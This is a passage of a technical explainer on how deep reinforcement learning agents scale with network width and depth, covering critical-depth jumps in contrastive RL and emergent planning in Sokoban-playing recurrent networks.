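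The loss is now the cross-entropy between the target probabilities and the critic's. Its gradient with respect to each output score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, so no single target can produce an enormous correction at the output. Farebrother and colleagues found that this loss works better with noisy and moving targets.

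Replacing squared error with this loss improved performance by about 30% on single Atari games with a mixture-of-experts network, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 when one network learned many Atari games, and by 67% in robotic manipulation with transformers. These figures compare two losses on large networks, so they measure how much of a network's capacity went unused with squared error.

The method sometimes needs adjustment. When Nauman and colleagues tried it in BRO, it made training unstable, and many runs failed to finish. SimbaV2 successfully combines a related loss with its reward scaling. Its average score fell from 0.892 to 0.846 when its developers replaced that loss with squared error.

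### The connection between seeing and deciding

Agents that learn from images usually have two parts. The encoder, made of convolutional layers, turns the image into a grid of features. Dense layers, in which every unit connects to every input, then turn these features into value estimates. Widening the dense layers has been particularly harmful.

In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on 20 Atari games with Rainbow, a value-based agent. When they made the layer before the output eight times wider, performance fell by about 40%. They replaced this layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks that run in parallel. In their version, Soft MoE, each expert receives its own weighted blend of the features from different places in the image. Going from one expert to eight improved performance by 20%.

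Fewer units went inactive in these networks, and their features had a higher effective rank. Obando-Ceron and colleagues attribute the gain largely to the structure of the layer rather than to the added parameters. When they shrank the eight experts until the network had about as many parameters as the original, it performed just as well as with full-size experts.

Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced the problem to the connection between the encoder and the first dense layer:

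- When they made every layer four times wider, most of the inactive units were in the dense layers.
- Widening only the first dense layer, until the network had as many parameters as the fully widened one, lowered performance by nearly the same amount.
- Removing most of the weights from the dense part alone worked better than removing them throughout the network.
- Adding more convolutional layers before the widened dense layer improved performance dramatically, even though it made the network larger still.

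Their remedy, global average pooling, averages each feature over all positions in the image. Suppose the encoder produces 32 features at each of 11 × 11 positions, and the first dense layer has 512 units. Connecting every encoder output to every unit requires 32 × 121 × 512 weights, or about 2 million. After pooling, 32 values remain and the connection needs 16,384 weights. If the dense layer becomes eight times wider, it needs about 16 million weights without pooling and 131,000 with it.

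With pooling, widening the network improved performance on Atari instead of hurting it. Pooling also beat mixtures of experts, pruning and layer normalization in the same agent, and it helped in Procgen. All the tests used images, so they do not show whether a similar bottleneck would help agents that receive joint angles or unit positions. Averaging discards where a feature occurred, which could matter in a game that depends on exact positions.

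### Predicting how value-based agents scale

Once training is stable, its demands become fairly predictable. Rybkin and colleagues studied the update ratio σ, the number of training updates per step of experience. They used three algorithms on 12 control tasks and found that the experience needed to reach a given return follows

D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is the minimum data that the task requires, and α and β are fitted constants. More updates per step reduce the data needed, down to that minimum. They also make overfitting and plasticity loss more likely, so the best batch size and learning rate fall as σ rises. Laws fitted to runs that used fewer resources predicted the requirements of runs that used more, but each fit compared only networks of the same size.

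Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added network size. They used the BRO and SimbaV2 designs with widths from 256 to 4,096 units and batches of 4 to 4,096 steps. Their equation has an extra term for the number of parameters N:

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

A larger network therefore needs less experience to reach the same return, though the savings shrink as networks grow. On four tasks, the equation's predictions of the experience needed were off by an average of 10% for the settings used to fit it and 18% for settings beyond their range.

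Batch size matters in a way that it doesn't for language models. Larger batches lowered every network's TD error on the experience it was trained on. On held-out experience, they increased the error of small networks but not of large ones. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. A small network has to share features between many situations, so fitting the targets for some worsens the estimates for others, and those estimates become the next targets.

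To test this explanation, they trained a second critic on the first critic's targets, without letting it influence them. When the first critic was small, the second had a high error on held-out experience regardless of its size, but when the first was large, even a much smaller second critic did well. The quality of the targets mattered more than the capacity to fit them.

Their rule for the largest safe batch is

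B = a / (σ^α × (1 + bN^−β))

with its own fitted constants. B rises with network size until the update ratio becomes the only limit. At eight updates per step, the best batch size varied about 40-fold between network sizes. An experimenter who tunes the batch on a small network and reuses it for a large one could therefore handicap the large one.

A poorly chosen batch size usually slows learning moderately. Batches between one sixteenth and one eighth of the predicted best size required 52% more experience, and batches 8 to 16 times too large required 30% more. When Fu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and raised network size and update ratio together, as their law recommends, agents needed only 3% more experience on average. This is probably because larger networks call for larger batches and higher update ratios call for smaller ones, so the two effects partly cancel. They don't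 cancel when only network size changes, and needing 50% more experience could determine whether an agent leaves a plateau before the budget runs out.

### Were the gains smooth or sudden?

Most of the gains were smooth. BRO's performance rose and levelled off as its critic grew, SimBa and SimbaV2 improved over a range of sizes, and Fu and colleagues could fit a smooth curve to the amount of experience their agents needed. The gains also came mostly on tasks that small networks already partly solved, as Wang and colleagues had said of earlier attempts. In the opening table, for example, the small network scored at least 404 on every task, and Rainbow could already play Atari games before anyone added experts to its network.

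These results don't exclude jumps on individual tasks. The size comparisons mostly average over several tasks, which can hide such jumps. The law for experience can also miss them, because it predicts how much experience a network needs to reach a certain return and doesn't cover networks that never reach it. Fu and colleagues mention that some tasks benefit from larger models "to begin learning", which could mean a threshold in size or just a long plateau.

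The largest improvements came from changing the design or the algorithm. On the dog tasks, BRO's network scored 763.5, while a plain network trained with the same algorithm scored 167. The full BRO agent reached more than 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 18 for an earlier SAC-based agent. Someone who looked only at the published scores might think that larger networks had suddenly gained an ability, even though much of the improvement came from a better way of training them. The clearest candidates for real jumps in performance with size come from Wang and colleagues, who trained very deep networks with a different learning objective.

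For forecasting, this weakens the evidence from past failures more than it strengthens the case for future jumps. A large agent that failed in 2021 may have failed because of problems that researchers can now fix. But a fix that makes larger networks useful doesn't mean they will gain any particular ability.

### Diagnosing a failed run

An experimenter should record the following measurements for every network size. Several symptoms often appear together, so the best way to confirm a suspected cause is to apply a remedy for it in a second run and check whether performance recovers.

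| Symptom in the training run | Likely cause | Measurement that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates keep rising while the return does not | The critic's errors feed into its own targets | Average estimate compared with the highest possible discounted return |
| Loss on the replay buffer rises and the return collapses | Exploding gradients | Gradient norms of the actor and critic, which grow or spike |
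| Loss falls on training experience but rises on other experience | TD-overfitting, often from too large a batch for the network | TD error on held-out steps at several batch sizes |
| The agent learns at first, then stops adapting to new experience | Plasticity loss | Growing weight norm, falling effective learning rate, and recovery after a reset |
| An image-based agent gets worse as its dense layers grow | Poor connection between encoder and dense layers | Share of inactive units in the dense layers, with and without pooling |
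| The agent treats clearly different situations alike | Collapsed representation | Effective rank of the last hidden layer |

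## Examine the clearest case of jumps with network depth

Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals, using networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. On several tasks, performance jumped at a certain number of layers, which they call the critical depth. With 4 layers, a humanoid threw itself towards the goal and fell, while with 16 it walked there upright. This is the best evidence so far that a larger agent can suddenly gain a new ability. How far it supports an inference from language models to deep reinforcement learning agents depends on how these agents learn, what the extra layers contributed, and whether the critical depth stays the same when something else about the agent changes.

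### How contrastive reinforcement learning works

The agents learned through contrastive reinforcement learning (contrastive RL), which doesn't require anyone to design a reward. Along with each observation, the agent receives a goal, such as a position to reach in a maze. The critic learns which actions tend to lead to which goals. Its examples come from the agent's history, since any situation the agent has reached can later serve as a goal it achieved. Researchers call this kind of training self-supervised because the right answers come from the data.

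One round of training has five steps:

1. The agent tries to reach the goals it receives, and the training program stores its experience in a replay buffer.
2. The program picks a situation s, the action a that the agent took there, and a situation from later in the same episode. This later situation is the matching goal. It lies h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), which averages 100 steps when γ = 0.99.
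3. One network, the first encoder, turns s and a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a). A second encoder turns a goal g into another such list, ψ(g). The critic's score f(s, a, g) is minus the distance between the two lists, so closer pairs score higher. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but the loss requires it.)
4. The critic has to pick out the matching goal from among the goals of all the examples in the batch, and the program adjusts both encoders to make it better at this.
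5. The actor proposes an action for a given situation and goal, and the program adjusts the actor so that the critic's score for its action rises.

The loss in the fourth step, InfoNCE, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to the matching goal. For example i it is

−ln( exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) )

Suppose the batch contains three goals, with the matching one at distance 1 from φ(s, a) and the other two at distance 3. The matching goal gets a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 2e⁻³), or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If all three were equally far away, the probability would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. The real batches had 512 examples, so a critic that gives every goal the same probability has a loss of about 6.2.

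A well-trained critic's score reflects how much more likely an action makes reaching the goal. These scores rank actions in the same order as Q-values would if the agent earned a reward for being at the goal (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, *Three Steps at a Time*, 2026).

This training resembles a language model's more than ordinary deep RL does, but the agent still produces its own data. The loss is a cross-entropy over a set of candidates, as in next-token prediction. The correct answer is a state the agent reached and doesn't include the critic's own estimate, so errors can't feed back into the targets as they do in temporal-difference learning.

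### The networks and the tasks

Each network is a stack of residual blocks. A block contains four dense layers, each followed by layer normalization and Swish, a smooth activation function. Depth is the total number of dense layers in the blocks, so a 64-layer network has 16 blocks. Wang and colleagues gave the actor and both encoders the same depth, normally with 256 units per layer. Deep networks did much worse without layer normalization, or when the more common ReLU replaced Swish.

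The ten tasks involve a four-legged "ant" in mazes, a humanoid on open ground and in mazes, and a robot arm that moves objects. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the score is the number of those steps that the agent (or the object it must move) spends near the goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
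| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4× |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios can mislead because the baseline scores are close to zero. In Humanoid Big Maze, the 64-layer agent spent only about 6% of the episode near the goal. The result for the humanoid on open ground is much stronger, since that agent went from almost never being at the goal to spending most of the episode there.

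The critical depth varied between tasks. It was 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze, where the agent has to get past a wall. Videos of the humanoid showed different behaviour at different depths:

- With 4 layers, it fell or threw itself towards the goal.
- With 16 layers, it walked upright to the goal.
- With 64 layers, in the U-Maze, it struggled to get around the wall and collapsed.
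- With 256 layers, it folded forward and propelled itself over the wall, or sat on the wall and wormed its way across.

Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* describes the humanoid catapulting itself over the wall to reach the goal faster than by walking around it. Nobody had rewarded or demonstrated this manoeuvre. But the score and the behaviour changed at different depths. In the U-Maze, the score jumped at 64 layers, but the 64-layer agent in the video was still collapsing at the wall.

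Performance in the U-Maze continued to improve up to 1,024 layers. Only the encoders were that deep. Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers because its loss exploded early in training at 1,024.

### Depth compared with width

Wider networks also did better, but depth helped more. In the three tasks that Wang and colleagues compared, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed even the widest 4-layer networks, which had up to 2,048 units per layer.

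The difference in size is larger than the paper suggests. It states that the number of parameters grows linearly with width and quadratically with depth, but the reverse is true. A dense layer with w inputs and w outputs has w² weights, so d such layers have d × w². Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, and doubling the width quadruples it. Leaving out the input and output layers, each network has the following number of weights:

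| Layers | Units per layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 0.26 million |
| 8 | 256 | 0.52 million |
| 32 | 256 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 256 | 4.2 million |
| 4 | 2,048 | 16.8 million |
| 1,024 | 256 | 67 million |

The paper's figure for 32 layers of 256 units, about 2 million weights, agrees with this count. Its figure for 4 layers of 2,048 units, about 35 million, is twice what this count gives. Even by the lower count, the 8-layer network outperformed the 4-layer one with one thirty-second as many weights.

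A forecast based on parameter count would therefore have missed these jumps. For language models, by contrast, Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly mattered as long as its total size stayed the same.

Larger batches made little difference to 4-layer networks on the humanoid task but improved deeper ones. Fu and colleagues similarly found that larger critics tolerate larger batches. Deepening the critic alone helped most in Arm Push Easy, while deepening the actor mattered more in Ant Big Maze, and the humanoid task needed both.

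### Better data or better learning?

A deeper agent that reaches more of the maze also collects more varied experience, so it might do better only because it has better data. To separate the effects of depth and data, Wang and colleagues trained three agents at once. One, the collector, acted in the environment and filled a replay buffer. The other two, a deep learner and a shallow learner, trained only on that buffer, so they had the same data and differed only in depth.

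| Collector | Shallow learner | Deep learner |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, for example 32 layers | Much worse than the deep learner | Good performance |
| Shallow, for example 4 layers | Poor performance | Similarly poor performance |

The pattern was the same in all three environments tested. In the top row, the shallow learner fell behind even with the deep collector's data, so better data alone don't explain the gain. The bottom row shows that depth alone can't make up for experience that covers too little of the environment.

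Wang and colleagues attribute the gap in the top row to expressivity, the range of behaviours a network could produce with some setting of its weights. But the experiment shows only that the deep network learned more from the same data. Some setting of the shallow network's weights might produce the same behaviour, but training might fail to find it.

Together, the two effects could help make the gains sudden. A slightly better learner that gets a little further into the maze collects data there, learns from it and gets further still. A small difference in learning ability could grow into a large difference in performance. A language model learning from a fixed body of text has no such loop. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results with the shallow collector.

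In a maze where the ant must first move away from the goal, the 4-layer critic had learned to give high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze.

Another experiment tested whether the agents could combine short trips into longer ones, an ability called stitching. In this version of a U-shaped maze, the agents trained only on goals at most 3 units from the start and then had to reach goals further away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away. Networks with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the hardest goal, at the far end of a 6-unit span. What the deeper networks learned therefore extended beyond their training goals, though only within the same maze.

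### Where extra depth did not help

Wang and colleagues found no comparable gain with SAC or with TD3, a similar algorithm that also uses temporal-difference learning. Both algorithms stopped improving at 4 layers or got worse with more. Two methods that imitate the agent's own successful attempts failed on the humanoid and in Ant Big Maze at every depth, although one improved with depth in Arm Push Easy.

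Algorithms other than contrastive RL can also benefit from depth. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PQN and PPO improved with deeper networks when trained with modified residual connections and a different optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. With the standard optimizer, performance fell as the networks grew. Some of the failures of depth elsewhere may therefore be training problems like those that normalization fixed in wide networks.

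Depth also gave little benefit to agents that learned offline, from a fixed dataset. In two of three environments, performance dropped drastically as contrastive RL networks went from 4 to 64 layers, and in the third it rose slightly. This is some evidence against expressivity as the explanation for the gains from depth, because a more expressive network should be able to make better use of a fixed dataset too. The datasets may have had poor coverage, or the deep networks may have overfitted them.

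All the new abilities were ways of moving a body or an object. The Decoder's *RL agents go from face-planting to parkour* also points out that every result comes from simulation and that, apart from the stitching test, there was little testing under unfamiliar conditions.

### The critical depth can move

If a task required a certain depth, no change to the rest of the agent could make a shallower network succeed. Wang and colleagues' results include a counterexample. In Humanoid U-Maze, contrastive RL needed 64 layers for its jump, but SAC with a standard-sized network learned faster at first, and the 64-layer agent only caught up with it. Four papers from 2026 provide more direct evidence.

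**Rearranged connections.** In an ordinary residual network, each shortcut skips one block. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, let the network learn where its shortcuts should go. The output of block j becomes

x_j = F_j(x_{j−1}) + Σ p_ij x_i

where F_j is the block's own computation and the sum runs over the network's input and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The weights p_ij for each block add up to 1, and training adjusts them along with everything else. Setting the weight of the preceding block to 1 gives back the ordinary design. A 16-layer network has four blocks and therefore needs only ten of these weights.

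With this change, 16-layer contrastive RL networks could match or surpass ordinary 64-layer ones. The tests covered the humanoid on open ground, Ant Big Maze and two arm tasks. The evidence is fairly thin because the researchers tuned one setting separately for each task and reported several seeds for their language models but not for these runs.

Their mathematical analysis helps explain why connections can matter so much. They studied a network of three linear layers, which can represent the same functions wherever the shortcut goes, so the shortcut's position affects only how easily the network learns. With a shortcut around the first layer, there are starting weights from which the error falls no faster than 1/t², where t is training time. With a shortcut around the first two layers, the error falls exponentially from any sufficiently small starting weights. Cutting the error by another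 factor of 100 then takes a fixed extra time, whereas at a rate of 1/t² it takes nine times as long as the training so far. The same has not been proven for the robots' nonlinear networks, but ten extra weights probably added little expressivity.

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a fall or similar failure ends the episode. Ordinary contrastive RL gives a short, failed attempt as much weight as a long, successful one. The paper instead weights the critic's examples by the share of the discounted future that the agent survives. If one action leads to a fall after 10 more steps and another keeps the agent going for 500, then with γ = 0.99 these shares are 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.99. The method also adds the logarithm of the predicted share to the score that the actor is trained to maximize.

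With the correction, 8-layer networks matched or outperformed uncorrected 64-layer ones on every task in their depth comparison. They used five seeds, but they made the ground more slippery and weakened some of the humanoid's joints, which makes falls more common and the correction more useful. Extra depth still helped on the hardest tasks. Performance on most of the easier ant tasks levelled off at 8 to 16 layers, while performance on Humanoid U-Maze kept improving up to 256 layers.

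Korniak and colleagues had the critic evaluate sequences of three actions and the actor choose three actions at a time. In Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network with this change did as well as an ordinary 16-layer one. On the humanoid task, the modified agent did at least as well as the ordinary one at every depth, but the change did not replace depth there.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contrastive loss. Its critic predicts, for each future step, the probability that the agent reaches the goal at that step if it hasn't already. For example, if this probability is 10% at every step, the chance that the agent still hasn't reached the goal after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The value of an action is minus the discounted sum, over future steps, of the chance that the agent hasn't yet reached the goal, so the agent prefers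 actions that get it there sooner.

Survival RL also improved with depth, which shows that the effect isn't specific to the contrastive loss. With 32 layers, it clearly beat 64-layer contrastive RL in 7 of 12 environments. In Arm Push Easy, it came close to the best possible score with 4 layers, while contrastive RL needed 16 to do about as well. The humanoid began to succeed at 8 layers and spent nearly 600 steps at the goal with 32. Some settings also differed, including a batch twice as large for the humanoid, so the objective may not account for the whole improvement.

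The critical depth therefore depends on the combination of task, architecture and learning method. A 2025 estimate that a task required 64 layers could have been wrong by a factor of eight a year later, even though the task had not changed. Depth remains useful in most of these experiments, but the depth at which an ability appears is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Could the score, the seeds or the training time produce the jumps?

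Measuring performance by time near the goal can exaggerate a gain, because the agent has to reach the goal and then stay there. Suppose a humanoid needs 100 steps to reach the goal, falls with probability q at each step and can't get up again. Its expected time at the goal is the sum of (1 − q)^t from t = 100 to t = 1,000.

| Risk of falling per step | Chance of arriving upright | Expected steps at the goal |
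|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 7 |
| 1% | 37% | 37 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 120 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 538 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the chance of arriving rises about sevenfold, while the score rises about eightyfold. Steady progress in balancing could therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

The same score, time at the goal, can also fail to show a gain at all. In the basic version of survival RL, the humanoid only had to touch the goal. The share of episodes in which it succeeded rose from under 40% with 4 layers to 100% with 32 layers. Its time at the goal stayed negligible at every depth, however, because it lunged at the target and fell. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the objective to require the agent to stay at the goal for 32 steps in a row, both measures rose with depth.

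The difference between falling and walking is visible in the videos, so it isn't an artifact of the score. But a video shows one episode, and Wang and colleagues did not count how often each behaviour occurred. Plotting the share of episodes in which the humanoid stays upright, or crosses the wall, would show whether those abilities appeared as suddenly as the score rose. Each network in the main comparison was also twice as deep as the one before, so what looks like a jump at 64 layers could be a gradual rise between 32 and 64.

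Chance is an unlikely explanation for the jump in the humanoid's score on open ground. The main comparison used five seeds at each depth. The mean score was 12.6 (standard error 1.3) with 4 layers and 649 (standard error 19) with 64. With five runs, no single run can lie more than four standard errors from the mean, so every 4-layer run must have scored below 18 and every 64-layer run above 570. If both depths had the same chance of success, the probability that all five 4-layer runs would fail and all five 64-layer runs would succeed would be at most 1 in 1,024.

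The maze results are less certain. In Humanoid Big Maze, the 64-layer network scored 59 with a standard error of 21. Two runs scoring 5 steps and three scoring 95 would give almost the same figures, so depth may have raised the share of runs that succeed without making success reliable. Most of the other experiments, including the one with the collector, used three seeds.

Training time is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. All depths trained for the same number of steps on a given task, and nobody has shown that the 4-layer humanoid would still fail after ten times as many. In one comparison, the 32-layer humanoid reached a score of 400 in about 15% fewer steps than the 16-layer one, and the 4-layer one never reached it. Deeper networks thus learned faster as well as reaching higher scores, and the shallow one may have been on a long plateau. The collector experiment suggests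 that more training might not be enough, because a shallow agent that explores poorly keeps producing poor data. Training the 4-layer humanoid for much longer, with some episodes starting close to the goal, could test this.

### Depth does something else in language models

Even if the jumps are real, they may have little in common with those in language models. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effects of width, depth and data on the loss of about 200 language models. The part of the loss that depended on depth fell smoothly, roughly halving each time the number of layers doubled. Most of the middle layers made small changes of similar size, and these changes were smaller in deeper models. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do much the same work and average out one another's errors, instead of each building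 on the one before.

Adding depth may still produce sudden gains in a language model's individual abilities, since a smooth loss can hide them. But the evidence for sudden gains in language models comes from increasing model size in general, not from adding layers alone. In Baherwani and colleagues' artificial task, extra attention heads helped and extra layers did not. The humanoid's jump came from extra layers in a network without attention, and it depended on data the agent had to collect itself. The jump supports the premise that a larger agent can gain a new behaviour suddenly, but gives no reason to expect the same gains that language models showed.

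## Work out what the network must be able to represent

Wang and colleagues attributed the jumps they saw to expressivity. That explanation holds only if the shallow networks could not represent the new behaviour at all. Anyone who expects an ability to appear once an agent is "large enough" is assuming the same about smaller agents.

Taken literally, "large enough" is nearly always achievable and hardly ever useful. A sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any rule for choosing actions, if necessary by memorizing an answer for each situation. But in Sokoban, the player and four boxes can stand in about 38 million arrangements in an empty 8 × 8 room, and every new layout of walls and targets needs its own answers. A network of realistic size has to work out its moves instead, and whether it can do so depends on four more specific requirements:

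| Requirement | How to estimate it | What a shortage looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential computation | Count the steps that have to wait for one another in the shortest known method | Success falls as problems need longer chains of steps, and extra thinking time often helps |
| Memory | Count the past events that the agent must tell apart after they have disappeared from view; m possibilities take log₂ m bits | Success falls as the agent has more to keep track of |
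| Inputs | Look for two situations that call for different actions but look identical to the network | Performance levels off at the same point for every network size |
| Outputs | Write out the behaviour using only the actions available | The network contains the relevant information but never acts on it |

Extra layers add sequential computation. Widening a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one move to the next, adds memory. Making the network larger doesn't change its inputs or the actions it can take.

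### How far information travels before a move

Suppose an agent stands in a winding corridor, 25 cells from the goal, and has to find out whether the corridor leads there. Its network uses 3 × 3 convolutions, so each layer computes a cell's new values from that cell and its eight neighbours. The network could solve the problem as follows:

1. Mark the goal.
2. In each layer, mark every open cell that adjoins a marked one.
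3. After 25 layers, the mark reaches the agent.

A network with nine layers traces only nine cells of the route. Beyond that, it has to rely on a rule of thumb, such as heading straight for the goal.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) got more computation out of a small network by reusing its layers. Its Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a recurrent network whose internal state has the same grid layout as the game. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them three times, called ticks, before each move.

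| Network | Layer applications before move 1 | Before move 2 | Before move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 9 layers | 9 | 9, starting again | 9, starting again |
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | 18 in total | 27 in total |

The DRC can therefore trace the 25-cell route by its third move, provided that the first two moves do no harm. Early moves can do permanent harm in Sokoban because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there.

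The figure of 25 assumes that information moves one cell at a time, but a network can need fewer layers. If it also spreads marks from the agent's end, the two sets of marks meet after about 13 layers, and an output layer that reads the whole grid can use the result at once. Attention can also connect distant cells directly. If each cell stores which cell comes next, it can look up the cell two steps ahead, then four, then eight, and so cover 25 steps in five rounds.

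The DRC has a shortcut too, which passes the average and maximum of each feature over the whole grid to every cell at the next tick. This summary can indicate that some box is stuck, but it can't describe a route. When Guez and colleagues removed the shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well.

Only the straight-line distance between cells sets a hard limit on how few layers the network can have. On a 10 × 10 board, nine 3 × 3 convolutional layers are enough for any cell to influence any other, but they may still not provide enough computation to follow a corridor that winds across the board.

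Guez and colleagues also compared different ways of applying layers nine times. Running one layer nine times was less effective than DRC(3,3), while running nine different layers once each led to slower learning but eventually caught up. The nine-layer version eventually solved 94% of harder levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). The number of parameters therefore mattered as well as the number of steps.

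### Memory, inputs and outputs

If six keys can each be one of four colours, an agent that has to remember their colours must distinguish 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, which takes 12 bits. A network with no internal state can't do this, however large it is, unless its input includes past observations. Recurrent networks usually have enough space. On a 10 × 10 board, for example, the state of DRC(3,3) consists of 19,200 numbers. Learning to store the right things and keep them up to date is the difficult part.

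*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) examined this kind of failure in language-model agents that kept a written record of the world and updated it after every step. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. GPT-4o mini could handle somewhat larger puzzles. Near the point of collapse, the record usually became unreliable before the agent made its first invalid move, typically two steps earlier.

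If agents trained by RL fail in the same way, a slightly better memory could turn failure into success on a task of fixed difficulty, and performance would appear to jump with network size. But the collapse may be less abrupt than it seems. The number of things to track doubled from one setting to the next, and Song and Cai chose this puzzle partly because success fell by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings in a pilot test.

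Missing inputs are easier to diagnose. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but a network that receives only the current position can't detect the repetition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a simpler example. Two situations look the same, but the agent has to take action a in one and action b in the other to reach its goal. An agent that always responds to the same view with the same action never reaches it, no matter how many layers its network has. One that chooses at random eventually does, and so could one that remembers its last move.

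A network may have an ability that its outputs can't express. An agent that can only walk can't write down the sum of two numbers, but it could give the answer by walking to one of ten numbered doors. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network, DRC(3,3), that could play only on 10 × 10 boards because its output layer required exactly that many cells. They replaced this layer with a simple formula that reads the next move from the network's internal state and pools the result over the board. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, with no retraining of its recurrent layers.

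The modified network also shows that more thinking time does not always help. In zig-zag corridors, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 cells but failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however much thinking time it had, so a shortage of sequential computation can't fully explain those failures.

### Agents that learned to plan in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC by ordinary actor-critic learning, without giving it the rules of Sokoban or a search procedure. They compared it with other networks on levels that none of them had seen in training:

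| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| Residual network | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, with a built-in simulator of future moves | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid layout | 5% | 74% |

Size does not explain this ranking. Taufeeque and colleagues, who retrained some of these networks, counted 1.3 million parameters in DRC(3,3) and 3.1 million in the residual network. Recurrence alone does not explain it either, since the recurrent network without a grid did much worse.

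Within the DRC family, the larger network, DRC(3,3), generalized better than DRC(1,1), which has one layer, one tick and about a million parameters. When both were trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(1,1)'s solve rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while DRC(3,3)'s was only 6.5 points lower. With seven boxes instead of the usual four, DRC(1,1) lost 18.5% of its performance and DRC(3,3) lost 3.5%. DRC(3,3) also does about three times as much computation, so these results do not separate the effects of parameters and computation.

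Good play does not prove that a network plans, but researchers could use probes to read the plans of one Sokoban agent, a DRC(3,3), and could also change those plans. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

Besides the test with walking routes, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports one on levels built so that a box could reach a target by a short or a long route. Altering the plan made the agent push the box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

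Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar changes on standard difficult levels. Altering the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did in 49% of cases. This rose to 83% when they counted a case as successful if any of the three other directions worked without getting the box stuck. Altering the agent's planned walking direction worked in only 7% of cases, although the equivalent change had worked very well in the specially built levels. This is probably because the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes, and where it walks depends on that plan.

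When the researchers gave DRC(3,3) extra thinking time by making it stand still for six steps at the start, it solved 4.7% more of the medium-difficulty levels, and the plan the probe could read became longer and more accurate. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the agent had previously placed its first box about four steps too early. Guez and colleagues had found a similar gain for the DRC, but none for the recurrent network without a grid.

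The agent had even learned to give itself time to think. It had no action for standing still, so it sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced much of the circling. An estimate of the limit on an agent's sequential computation may therefore be too low if it is based on a single move.

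Researchers disagree about how the network plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a search that starts from the boxes and the targets at once, extends several routes in parallel and drops the bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found a single plan that improves over time, but no evidence that the network holds several plans at once and compares their values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that many of the DRC's internal channels directly represent how strongly the agent tends to move in a particular direction, either soon or later on.

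Planning appeared early in training. Most of the benefit from thinking time developed within the first 70 million of 2 billion steps. Performance on medium-difficulty levels then rose gradually:

| Steps | DRC(3,3) | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 48% | 19% |
| 500 million | 67% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 70% | 50% |
| 2 billion | 77% | 59% |

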